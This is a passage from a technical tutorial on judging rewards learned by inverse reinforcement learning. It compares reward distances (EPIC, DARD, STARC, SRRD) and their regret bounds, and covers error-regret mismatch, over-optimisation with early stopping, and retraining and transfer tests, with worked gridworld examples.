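so half the distance is sin(θ/2). It is 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike, 0.5 at 60 degrees, 0.71 at 90 degrees and 1 for opposite rewards. Skalse and Abate write that roughly perpendicular rewards are about 0.5 apart, but their formula gives 0.71. EPIC's distance has the same reading, because the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the canonical rewards if the coverage distribution draws states and actions in the same way as step 2.

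To see what 0.5 means, suppose the commuter's true rewards are 2 for the bridge, 1 for the tunnel and 0 for a ferry, and the learned rewards are 25, 5 and 15. Choosing a route at random earns an average of 1 under the true reward and 15 under the learned one. Subtracting these averages from the rewards leaves (1, 0, −1) and (10, −10, 0), and dividing each vector by its length gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). The distance between them is 1, and half of that is 0.5. This is the A, C, B example with equal gaps between the options, so a learned reward at 0.5 can rank the best route first and still lead the commuter to take the worst one when the bridge closes.

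### What each distance guarantees

| Distance | Ignores | Needs | Proven limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, scale | Coverage distribution | Upper, under any dynamics, relative to the size of the reward |
| DARD | Shaping, scale | Coverage distribution, model of the dynamics | None |
| STARC | Shaping, redistribution, scale | Dynamics, or samples from them | Upper and lower, in one environment, relative to the range of returns |

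The STARC guarantee covers any pair of policies. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The constant U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, so whenever the distance is large, the learned reward ranks some pair of policies badly. Any other measure with both bounds differs from a STARC distance by at most constant factors.

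For example, suppose the agent in layout B of the coin grid commits at the start to one of three plans, which keeps the arithmetic short: walking straight to the exit, which earns 2; fetching the coin first, which earns w; or waiting, which earns −6. The true value of w is 4, so the true reward is (2, 4, −6).

| Learned reward | Euclidean distance from the true reward | STARC distance, halved | Regret |
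|---|---|---|---|
| Coin weight 0 | 4 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Coin weight 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.100 | 2 |
| Coin weight 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Coin weight 400 | 396 | 0.41 | 0 |
| True reward × 10 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward × −0.01 | 7.6 | 1 | 10 |

In this case, the constant is easy to find. Let p and q be two lists of probabilities for the three plans, and suppose the learned reward ranks q at least as high as p. Then v·(p − q) ≤ 0, so the true loss from using q is

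7.48 u·(p − q) ≤ 7.48 (u − v)·(p − q) ≤ 7.48 · 2d · √2 = 21.2d

where 7.48 is the length of the true reward and √2 the largest possible distance between p and q. For a coin weight of 2.1, the bound is 1.9. Every wrong plan costs at least 2, so this is enough to guarantee that the agent fetches the coin. For 1.9, the bound is 2.1 and the agent does lose 2. In larger environments the constants are usually much looser.

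The weight of 400 causes no loss here despite its large distance, because the best plan is unchanged. But a reward with that weight ranks a policy that fetches the coin half the time and waits otherwise, whose true value is −1, above walking straight to the exit. If training stops before the policy is fully optimised, it could produce that worse policy.

### EPIC's bound and the objection to it

Gleave and colleagues prove that the policy trained on the learned reward has a regret of at most

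16K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

if it is optimal for that reward. D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ the length of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the optimal policies for the two rewards. It has to be large if those policies often make transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. With 64 states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 16,384. For γ = 0.9 and a reward of length 1, the bound is then 2.6 million times the distance, in a task where no return can exceed 10. The bound shows that regret vanishes as the distance does, but it is rarely useful as a number.

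Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC gives no bound on worst-case regret as they define it, relative to the range of possible returns. Their objection and EPIC's own regret bound are both correct, because EPIC's bound scales with the size of the reward, which can be very large while the range of returns is tiny. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, and each leads to x or y with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for the left button and the other gives −1, while both give 0 for the right button. Now add 1,000 to both rewards for reaching x and −1,000 for reaching y. The additions cancel on average, so the two rewards still prefer different buttons, and optimizing one gives the lowest possible return under the other. But their correlation over the four possible transitions is almost perfect, and the EPIC distance is only 0.0005. EPIC's own bound still holds because ‖R‖ is about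 2,000, which makes the bound 16K/(1 − γ), well above the actual loss of 1.

The objection is decisive for an engineer whose environment is fixed, but weaker if the dynamics may change. If one button leads to x more often than the other by over 0.05 percentage points, it is the better choice under both rewards, so EPIC correctly rates the two rewards as nearly the same for almost every other environment.

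The slippery grid from the discussion of wrong dynamics shows the opposite case. Its two rewards are equivalent on the slippery floor and opposite on a dry one, so the halved STARC distance between them is 0 under the slippery dynamics and 1 under the dry dynamics. EPIC with uniform distributions gives 0.46 for both floors, since it doesn't use the dynamics. An engineer who measured STARC only on the slippery floor would not find out that the rewards are opposite when the floor is dry.

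EPIC distance also gives no lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give one in every environment, because regret is always zero in environments where the agent's actions make no difference. STARC avoids this by using the dynamics of a particular environment. But EPIC distance can be above zero even when the difference between two rewards doesn't matter in any environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two rewards that are positive only for a single action, one larger when the action leads to x and the other larger when it leads to y. Both rank policies by how often they take that action, whatever the dynamics.

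Nobody has shown that a small DARD distance implies low regret. Skalse and colleagues also construct a three-state loop where two rewards agree on every possible transition, but DARD still assigns them a nonzero distance because they differ on impossible ones.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures in 2023 on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. For each pair, they trained a policy on each reward, judged it by the other, and averaged the two regrets as fractions of the range of returns. These are the correlations between distance and regret:

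| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Plain Euclidean distance | 0.304 |
| Euclidean distance after removing scale only | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, Euclidean | 0.856 |
| STARC, with sums of absolute values instead | 0.873 |

Removing scale matters a great deal. The STARC version without that step scored 0.146, below plain Euclidean distance. The choice of norm matters about as much as the choice of method, since DARD reached 0.861 with a different norm. The test used random rewards and exactly known dynamics, which made it easier for STARC than most practical problems.

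STARC distances were much less reliable when the researchers had to estimate them from samples on a simulated robot arm. The scale ran from 0 to 2 because they didn't halve the distance. A shaped copy of the true reward should have scored 0 but scored 0.90, and the true reward's negative scored 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates still ranked the five rewards in a sensible order. Anyone who estimates a distance this way should include a shaped copy of the true reward as a control, because 0.90 would otherwise look like a serious error.

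In 2020, Gleave and colleagues tested rewards learned by IRL and by other methods on a task in which an agent had to move round a wall to a goal. Policies trained on the true reward earned −5.2. Adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy together, produced two rewards at EPIC distances of 0.57 and 0.78 from the true one. The policies trained with them earned −5.4 and −5.1, so judging the rewards by those policies would have made both look good. But new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards earned −27 and −31. Two other rewards, learned from numerical labels and from comparisons, had distances of 0.04 and 0.07, and their policies earned about −5.5.

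The same study shows how EPIC can fail. The researchers built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near a "mirage" on the far side of the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 with transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 with the expert's, because both policies rarely went near the mirage. A policy trained on this reward earned −30. Mixing the two policies raised the distance to 0.40, because the expert's moves took the agent around the wall and the random moves then took it off the expert's path. This failure is a serious risk for IRL, because the available transitions usually come from the expert.

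The problem with impossible transitions that DARD was meant to fix also arises with learned rewards. In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues compared two learned rewards for a robot arm, one fitted to numerical labels, whose policy earned a return of 82, and one learned from comparisons, whose policy earned 33. With random coverage, EPIC put the comparison-based reward closer to the true one, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the label-based reward. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the comparison-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one, though the gap is small for such a difference in return. Wulfe and colleagues advise against DARD where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps towards a goal, because noise in the learned reward then dominates.

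A newer measure addresses missing transitions. On a 10 × 10 grid, EPIC's formula calls for at least 10,000 transitions, but an agent that can only step to neighbouring cells will see fewer than 400. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, tested the effect on rewards that differed only by shaping and so should all have had the same canonical value. The standard deviation of that value was 0 with all transitions present, 2.84 with a third missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

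The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes most of its averages over states that follow one another in the data, and adds four correction terms so that shaping still cancels out. In tests ranging from gridworlds to StarCraft II, it was better than EPIC and DARD at matching rewards inferred by IRL to the agents they came from. Regret provably goes to zero as the distance does, but the proof applies to the full reward function, and the estimate from sparse data is only an approximation. SRRD also requires more computation than EPIC. With samples of 1,000 for each average, it needs about a billion operations, compared with about a million for EPIC.

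### Choosing a distance

For a small environment with known dynamics, STARC is the best choice because it can be computed exactly and its guarantee concerns the regret that matters. If the policy will run in a different environment, the calculation should use that environment's dynamics. An engineer who can list the likely environments can compute a STARC distance for each. EPIC is more suitable when the new dynamics are unknown, provided the learned reward gives sensible values on transitions absent from its training data.

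In larger environments, STARC needs an estimate of V. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this takes nearly as much work as training a policy, which the distance was supposed to avoid. This is partly true, but V belongs to a fixed policy and is easier to learn than an optimal one. For neural network rewards, DARD is an alternative if there is a good simulator and the dynamics will stay the same, and SRRD is an alternative if there is only a fixed set of recorded transitions. With EPIC, DARD or SRRD, the transitions should come from a mixture of expert and exploratory behaviour.

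Computing any of these distances requires a second reward to compare with the learned one. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, recommends them for offline evaluation on datasets that contain the true reward, which in practice are mostly benchmarks. If querying the true reward takes a lot of resources, Gleave and colleagues suggest building a proxy within a known distance ε of it. The learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the proxy plus ε.

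Without a reference reward, one can still compare candidate rewards with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and from different data, because a larger group is more likely to be correct. This is reasonable only if the methods make different mistakes, and IRL methods that share a wrong model of the demonstrator make the same ones.

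## Predicting the loss from the size of the reward error

The guarantees for EPIC and STARC contain constants that are hard to calculate in large environments. A simpler bound applies if the learned reward is close to the true reward for every action in every state.

### An error that is small everywhere

Suppose the learned reward never differs from the true reward by more than ε. Under any policy, the two expected returns then differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which adds up to ε/(1 − γ). Let J be the true expected return and Ĵ the expected return under the learned reward. If π⋆ is optimal for the true reward and π̂ for the learned one, then

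J(π⋆) ≤ Ĵ(π⋆) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The first and last steps replace one reward with the other, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher value than π̂ under the learned reward. So regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ = 0.9.

No bound smaller than 2ε/(1 − γ) holds in general. For example, an agent might choose once between two jobs, one that pays 2ε per step forever and one that pays nothing. If the learned reward is ε for both jobs, its error is only ε, but the agent may pick the unpaid job and lose 2ε/(1 − γ).

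For a task with at most H steps and no discounting, the same argument bounds regret by 2Hε, which is 12ε in the coin grid. Returns in layout B range from −6 to 4, so regret can't exceed 10, and the bound is useless once ε passes 0.83. It is loose because it allows for an error at every step. If only the coin's weight is wrong, the error enters the return at most once, and regret can't exceed the error. With a coin weight of 1.9 instead of 4, the actual loss is 2, compared with a bound of 2.1 from this reasoning and 25.2 from the general formula.

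It makes sense to remove potential shaping before measuring ε, since shaping can make ε huge without affecting the policy.

### Why a small average error guarantees less

Nobody can check a large reward function on every transition, so engineers usually have only an average error over some dataset, which can be tiny even when a few errors are large.

Suppose one transition in a thousand picks up a coin, and the learned reward leaves coins out. The average error is 4/1000 = 0.004. If the error were at most 0.004 everywhere, regret would be at most 12 × 0.004 = 0.048, but the regret in layout B is 2.

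A learned reward can have a low error on the data even though the policy trained on it has high regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. It happens mainly because training changes the policy, and the new policy may often make transitions that are rare in the data.

They ask which data distributions ensure that a small reward error leads to low regret. Let D(s, a) be the share of the data that falls on the state–action pair (s, a). Normalised regret is regret divided by the gap between the best and worst achievable returns, so it lies between 0 and 1. D is *safe* for a given ε and L if every learned reward whose average error over D is at most ε, as a fraction of the true reward's range, leads only to policies with normalised regret below L.

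If D covers every pair, some ε is small enough to make it safe. Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition in a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · (smallest D(s, a)) · L

Take 400 state–action pairs with equal coverage, γ = 0.9 and an allowed normalised regret of 0.1. Let the range of returns be ten times the range of rewards, which is the most favourable case possible with this γ. Then

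ε < (0.1/√2) × 10 × (1/400) × 0.1 ≈ 0.000177

The average error has to stay below about 0.00018 of the reward range. For rewards between 0 and 100, that is 0.018.

The limit of 0.000177 is so small because the whole error might be in one pair's reward. That reward would then be wrong by 400 × 0.000177, or 7.1% of the reward range. A policy that stays at that pair forever accumulates ten times this error after discounting, which is 7.1% of the range of returns and within the allowed 10%. Fluri and colleagues show that the condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible, so even the best condition could not guarantee safety in general for errors above 0.00025.

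Equal coverage is also the best case. If the rarest pair makes up a millionth of the data, the limit falls to 0.00000007. If some pair never appears, the formula gives no positive limit. This is normal in IRL, because an expert who always takes the same action in a state provides no data on the other actions there.

### A false reward where data are rare

The negative result has a short proof. Suppose a policy has normalised regret of at least L, and the state–action pairs it visits make up less than a share ε of the data. A learned reward can equal the true reward except on those pairs, where it takes the true reward's highest value. The average error is below ε, because the two rewards differ on less than a share ε of the data and never by more than the reward range. But the bad policy earns the highest possible learned reward at every step, so it is optimal for the learned reward.

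In layout B, the bad policy could be to wait in the starting cell for all six steps. The highest single reward is 5, for the step onto the exit, and the lowest is −1. If the learned reward for waiting at the start is 5, this policy has a learned return of 30, more than any other. Its true return is −6, the worst possible. If those six state–action pairs make up 0.1% of the data, the average error is only 0.001 of the reward range.

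Collecting different data doesn't always solve the problem. If a task has at least 1/ε bad policies that share no state–action pairs, at least one of them makes up no more than a share ε of any dataset, so no distribution is safe. With ε = 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that can write a harmful answer in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some style will always be rare in the training data, and a reward model can overrate it with almost no increase in average error.

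Fluri and colleagues also derive an exact test for safety, a set of linear inequalities on D. Constructing the inequalities requires knowing the true reward and the dynamics, which limits the test to toy problems.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from a trusted reference policy. Fluri and colleagues prove that, with full coverage and a small enough ε, a policy trained this way has lower regret than the reference policy, provided the reference isn't already optimal for the penalised true objective. This guarantee may be modest if the reference policy is poor.

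For a fixed ε, the mismatch remains even with the penalty, but the bad policy has to be rarer in the data, by an amount that depends on the penalty. They prove a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on a reward learned from people's comparisons and penalises KL divergence from the original model.

The penalty helps so little because a reward error that is small on average can still make the trained policy give a bad answer almost every time. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its learned reward. Suppose ordinary answers have a true reward of 1, and a bad answer with a true reward of 0 has a reference probability of 0.001. For the trained policy to give the bad answer 99% of the time, its learned reward must be log(99 × 999)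 = 11.5 above the others, or 12.5. The average error over the reference policy's answers is then about 0.0125. If the bad answer's reference probability is one in a million, its learned reward must be 19.4, but the average error is only 0.00002. The learned reward needed grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, so the average error needed falls as the answer gets rarer.

All of this is worst-case analysis, so a single bad reward function is enough for a distribution to count as unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that function. Lukas Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does much better than its worst case and leaves open how many real failures come from this mechanism.

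The risk is greater for flexible rewards, as it is when the model of the demonstrator is wrong. A neural network that takes the full state as input can give waiting in the starting cell its own reward, which a reward with one weight each for steps, exits and coins can't do.

### When the loss shrinks with the square of the error

The outlook is better for a policy trained with an entropy bonus, if the reward is linear in known features and the bonus counts as part of the objective. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an exact formula for the loss in this case. Let J⋆(θ) be the highest achievable sum of return and entropy bonus under the weights θ. If θ are the true weights and θ̂ the learned ones, the loss from training on θ̂ is

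J⋆(θ) − J⋆(θ̂) − (θ − θ̂)·μ(θ̂)

where μ(θ̂) is the feature counts of the policy trained on θ̂. This is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex curve and its tangent. The curve J⋆ shows the value of re-optimising the policy for each set of weights. The tangent at θ̂ shows the value of keeping the policy trained on θ̂ while the weights change. Near the point where they touch, the gap grows with the square of the distance. The loss also equals the entropy weight α times the KL divergence between the trajectories of the two policies.

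Treat the two routes in layout B as two actions, with the straight path worth 0 and the coin route worth 2 more. With α = 1, J⋆ is log(1 + e²) = 2.127. If the learned advantage is 1, the policy fetches the coin with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731, and the loss is

log(1 + e²) − log(1 + e) − (2 − 1) × 0.731 = 0.083

If the learned advantage is 1.5, the loss is 0.017, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a fifth. The table extends this to other coin weights and to a lower temperature (α).

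| Learned coin weight | Learned advantage | Loss, α = 1 | Loss, α = 0.1 | Loss, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.48 | 1.40 | 2 |
| 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.083 | below 0.001 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0 |

With α = 1, the jump at a coin weight of 2 disappears. With α = 0.1, it is already coming back.

For small errors, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss lies between 0.37 and 0.72 times Δ·HΔ, where Δ is the error in the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of J⋆ at the learned weights. For a learned advantage of 1, H is 0.197 and Δ is 1, so the loss must be between 0.072 and 0.141. How small the error must be depends on the temperature α. In this example the proof covers errors up to α, so at α = 0.1 it would cover only errors up to 0.1.

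H is zero in directions that the demonstrations can't identify, so errors there add nothing to this loss.

The squared error in the other directions falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so the loss does too. If the dynamics are deterministic and the model of the expert is correct, the average loss approaches αd/(2n), where d is the number of features. With one feature, 50 demonstrations and α = 1, the average loss is about 0.01.

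This loss includes the entropy bonus, but an engineer usually cares about plain return. At α = 1, a policy trained on the true advantage of 2 fetches the coin 88% of the time. A learned advantage of 1 lowers this to 73% and reduces plain return by 0.30, compared with a loss of 0.083 when the entropy bonus is included. A learned advantage of 1.5 reduces plain return by 0.13, so the plain loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the error, not its square. Overestimating the advantage as 3 raises plain return by 0.14 because the policy becomes less random.

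This result is consistent with the one on penalties. The bad answer's false reward of 12.5 is far too large an error for the quadratic bound to apply, even though the average error over the data is small.

The guarantee also gets weaker when the reward moves to another environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the regret there by the error in the transferred action values, averaged over the data, times

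C = B √(Aκ) / ((1 − γ) τ √p)

B is the largest action value, A is the number of actions and τ is the temperature. To get κ, divide the optimal policy's share of visits to each state–action pair by that pair's share of the data, and take the largest result. p is the smallest probability the optimal policy gives to any action. With B = 10, A = 4, κ = 10, γ = 0.9, τ = 1 and p = 0.01, C is about 6,300. An error of 0.01 in the action values then gives a bound of 63, which is too large to be useful when no action value exceeds 10. Lowering the temperature increases C further.

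### How more training can lower the true return

The bounds so far apply to a fully trained policy. During training, the true return may rise and then fall, even as the learned return keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation and link it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Layout B shows how this happens. As before, the agent commits at the start to one of three plans: walking straight to the exit, fetching the coin first, or waiting. The plans' true values are 2, 4 and −6, but under a learned reward that omits the coin, they are 2, 0 and −6. Training starts with each plan at probability 1/3 and changes the probabilities in the direction that raises the learned return fastest.

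| Stage | Straight | Coin | Wait | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1.33 | 0 |
| Waiting eliminated | 4/7 | 3/7 | 0 | 1.14 | 2.86 |
| Fully trained | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At first, nearly all the gain in learned return comes from waiting less, which also raises the true return. Once the probability of waiting reaches zero, the learned return can rise further only if the agent fetches the coin less often, which lowers the true return. Training with an entropy bonus and gradually lowering the temperature gives a similar curve, with a peak of 2.43 at a temperature of about 2.

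*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same geometry holds in every finite MDP. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is a linear function of these frequencies, and the achievable sets of frequencies form a polytope, a flat-faced solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space. If the learned and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the learned direction raises both returns until the policy reaches a face. Training then continues along the face in a different direction, and the true return may start to fall.

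This can happen at a face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the learned reward and the line perpendicular to that face. In the example, these angles are about 25 and 14 degrees. The second angle shrinks from one face to the next as training continues, so a fall becomes more likely.

Not every wrong reward has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output of a language model still ranks the outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm. It also cites work from 2025 that found four ways the true reward can change when a model picks the best of several outputs: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then rise.

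Karwowski and colleagues (2023) trained policies in gridworlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped environments, using rewards at various distances from the true one. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The fall tended to be larger when the reward was further from the true one and when the agent was more far-sighted. The number of states made no clear difference.

Language models show the same pattern. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), in a 2023 experiment true reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declined. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on scores from a list of grading criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the stand-in for true quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the training measure had climbed to 72% on the same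 questions. On science questions, the stand-in fell 22 points from its peak. These rewards did not come from IRL, but the geometric argument doesn't depend on the source of the reward.

### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues turn the geometry into a rule for stopping early. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the learned and true rewards. After each training step, divide the gain in learned return by the distance the policy moved, measured in discounted visits. Stop before the first step for which

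gain / distance < sin(θ) · ‖R̂‖

where ‖R̂‖ is the length of the learned reward after removing shaping and constants.

If a step makes an angle φ with the learned reward R̂, it raises the learned return by ‖R̂‖ cos φ per unit of distance. If the true reward can be up to an angle θ from the learned one, its angle with the step could be as large as φ + θ. The step lowers the true return if that angle is over 90 degrees, which is possible exactly when cos φ < sin θ. If the gain per unit of distance keeps falling during training, as it does when each step follows the steepest direction, stopping before the first such step gives the best worst-case true return of any policy reached during training.

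In the example with the missing coin, the length is 5.9 and θ is 25 degrees, so the threshold is about 2.5. While the agent is learning not to wait, the gain per unit of distance is 5.9 and training continues. The gain would then drop to 1.4, below the threshold, so training stops with a true return of 2.86 instead of 2.

The rule can also stop training too soon. With a learned coin weight of 2.1, the fully trained policy fetches the coin and earns 4. But the learned reward is nearly the same for the coin route and the straight path, so the gain per unit of distance drops to 0.07 once the agent no longer waits. The threshold for this reward is about 1.2, so training stops with a true return of 3.0. If the true reward had been slightly different, the next step would have been harmful, and the rule treats both cases the same way.

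In the 2023 experiments, the early-stopping rule prevented every fall in true return, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smallest in random MDPs, where the median was about 0.1%, and largest in gridworlds with a cliff. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where preventing a fall in true return is essential.

The hardest part is choosing θ. If a halved STARC distance d is available, the angle is 2 arcsin(d), so the distance of 0.21 for the missing coin gives an angle of about 25 degrees. Without the true reward, θ has to be estimated from expert judgements on a sample of behaviour, or guessed. If θ is set too high, training only stops earlier than it needs to, but if it is set too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the policy can end up as bad as one trained without the rule.

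## Testing the reward by training again and changing the environment

The bounds on regret describe the worst case. An engineer can measure how much a learned reward hurts performance in practice by training new policies on it and scoring them, first in the environment where the program learned the reward and then in a different one.

### The retraining test

1. Freeze the reward, including any running averages that the program uses to rescale it. Set aside the policy that the program trained along with it.
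2. Train new policies on the frozen reward from several random starts, in the original environment, until their learned return stops rising.
3. Score them under the true reward, next to the expert, the old policy and a policy trained from scratch on the true reward with the same algorithm.
4. Change the layout or the dynamics, train new policies there, and score them again. Run the old policy there too, without retraining, to see whether the reward is more useful than a copy of the behaviour.
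5. Repeat with several learned rewards, because two runs of the same IRL program can give different ones.

In the coin grid, the reward without the coin does well in layout A and fails only in layout B, so the fault doesn't show up until step 4.

| Old policy, original environment | New policies, original environment | New policies, changed environment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The reward is adequate for this kind of change |
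| Good | Good | Poor | The reward leaves something out, or depends on the old layout or dynamics |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The reward only worked together with the old policy |
| Poor | Good | Good | The old policy hadn't finished training |
| Good | Varies by run | Varies by run | Some runs find states with falsely high rewards, or training is unstable |

A poor score can also mean that training failed. Researchers can check this by using the learned reward to compare the poor policy with a good one, such as the policy trained on the true reward. The reward is wrong if the poor policy has the higher learned return, but if its return is lower, training hasn't yet found the behaviour that the reward favours. In layout B, the straight path has the higher learned return, so the reward is wrong.

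### Why the old policy can look better than its reward

Many IRL programs alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy, so the old policy is the product of the whole series of rewards, whereas freezing the reward keeps only the last one.

The commuter uses the bridge on 80% of mornings. A program could reward the bridge whenever its policy uses the bridge less often than that, and reward the tunnel whenever its policy uses the bridge more often. With small updates, the policy stays close to 80%, which looks like excellent imitation. But a new policy trained on the last reward will take the bridge every morning or never, depending on when the program stopped.

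Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of algorithm in *EvIL*. Older methods, including maximum entropy IRL, solve for the best policy after every change to the reward. Newer methods for neural networks take one small step on the reward and a few on the policy. This needs much less interaction with the environment but doesn't guarantee that the final reward can train a policy from scratch. In their experiments on simulated robots, rewards from standard deep IRL methods consistently failed to train a policy from scratch, even in the original environment.

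The old policy also spends the later part of its training near the expert's behaviour, whereas a new policy starts by acting at random, so it needs useful rewards in states the expert never visits. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that maximum entropy methods with flexible rewards tend to learn rewards that are high only near the demonstrations, so a policy that starts elsewhere gets little guidance.

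Slow learning can look like the same failure. Potential shaping can make the best policies much easier to find. If Φ is the best achievable return from each state and the dynamics are deterministic, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest immediate reward. Standard IRL objectives do not distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping, as Sapora and colleagues point out, so the program may return a correct reward that takes a very long time to optimise. If a new policy's return under the learned reward is still rising, the policy needs more training before anyone can attribute the failure to the reward.

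### Relearning experiments

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) use the term "relearning failure" for cases where a new policy trained on a frozen reward doesn't behave well. In experiments first presented in 2022, they learned rewards from comparisons of short clips instead of from demonstrations. A simulated judge compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They fitted a reward to the judge's choices while training the policy that produced the next clips.

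McKinney and colleagues varied how long the policy that produced the clips trained, from 1 million steps to 8 million, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, which made 50 policies per setting. Longer training improved the old policy but lowered the true return of the new ones. They suggest that the well-trained policy produced almost only good clips, so the reward model had little data on the clumsy movements that a new policy starts with. If this is right, IRL has the same problem, since expert demonstrations contain even less clumsy behaviour.

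In their second test, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms in a 20 × 20 grid. When a single neural network represented the reward, some new policies did much better than the old ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The old policies had rarely visited the other room, and the network sometimes assigned very high rewards to states there. The researchers computed the new policies directly instead of by trial and error, so unfinished training can't explain the failures. Averaging five networks solved the problem in all 20 runs, although it barely changed the old policies' scores.

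On a simpler 10 × 10 grid, however, longer training didn't harm the new policies, even though the reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps.

Rewards learned by IRL can pass the retraining test. *f-IRL* (2020) trained new agents to convergence on rewards learned from a single expert trajectory, then divided their true return by the expert's. Rewards from its own method and from maximum entropy IRL both produced policies with returns close to the expert's. But the adversarial IRL rewards that Gleave and colleagues tested the same year failed. Because results differ so much between methods and tasks, a good score for the original policy can't replace retraining.

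### Separating the goal from the dynamics

Adversarial IRL comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted rewards that still work when the dynamics change. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the policy's:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), the reward f plus an entropy bonus. If f can be any function of the state and action, f converges to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Training on this reward again amounts to behaviour cloning, and it fails when the expert's old actions no longer work.

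Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

h absorbs the shaping, and g is the reward to use in other environments. Because g depends only on the current state, it can't reward an action for where that action led under the old dynamics. They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state.

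The proof assumes we know the expert's full maximum entropy policy, so restricting the reward to depend only on the state doesn't determine the value of a coin that an optimal expert picks up on its way. The proof also requires a condition Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and a chain of such links must connect every pair of states.

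The condition fails for a commuter who drives from home through one of two toll booths to the office, and then straight home again. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward at home and −10 at both booths changes the value of each trip by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. This addition depends only on the state and has no effect on behaviour. But if a bypass opens, the addition makes skipping the booths look better by 9. If the commuter could also wait in any state, the condition would hold. The false reward would then predict endless waiting at home to collect the 9, so the demonstrations would rule that reward out.

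In the 2017 experiments, the version that learned a reward based only on the state recovered the true reward in random environments with 16 states, and policies trained on that reward were optimal under new dynamics. Policies trained on a reward that also depended on the action did little better than random under the new dynamics. In a maze whose wall had moved, only policies trained on the state-based reward reliably reached the goal.

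The hardest test was a four-legged robot with two legs disabled. New policies trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3 on average over five runs, only 41% of the 315.5 scored by policies trained on the true reward. The learned reward was still clearly useful, since a policy copied from the healthy robot scored −58.8.

Restricting the reward lowers performance when the true reward depends on actions. In the original HalfCheetah environment, where the robot is penalized for the force it uses, adversarial IRL scored 1,839.8 without the restriction and 891.9 with it.

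Several groups later reported poor transfer with adversarial IRL. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider decomposability too restrictive and propose replacing it with

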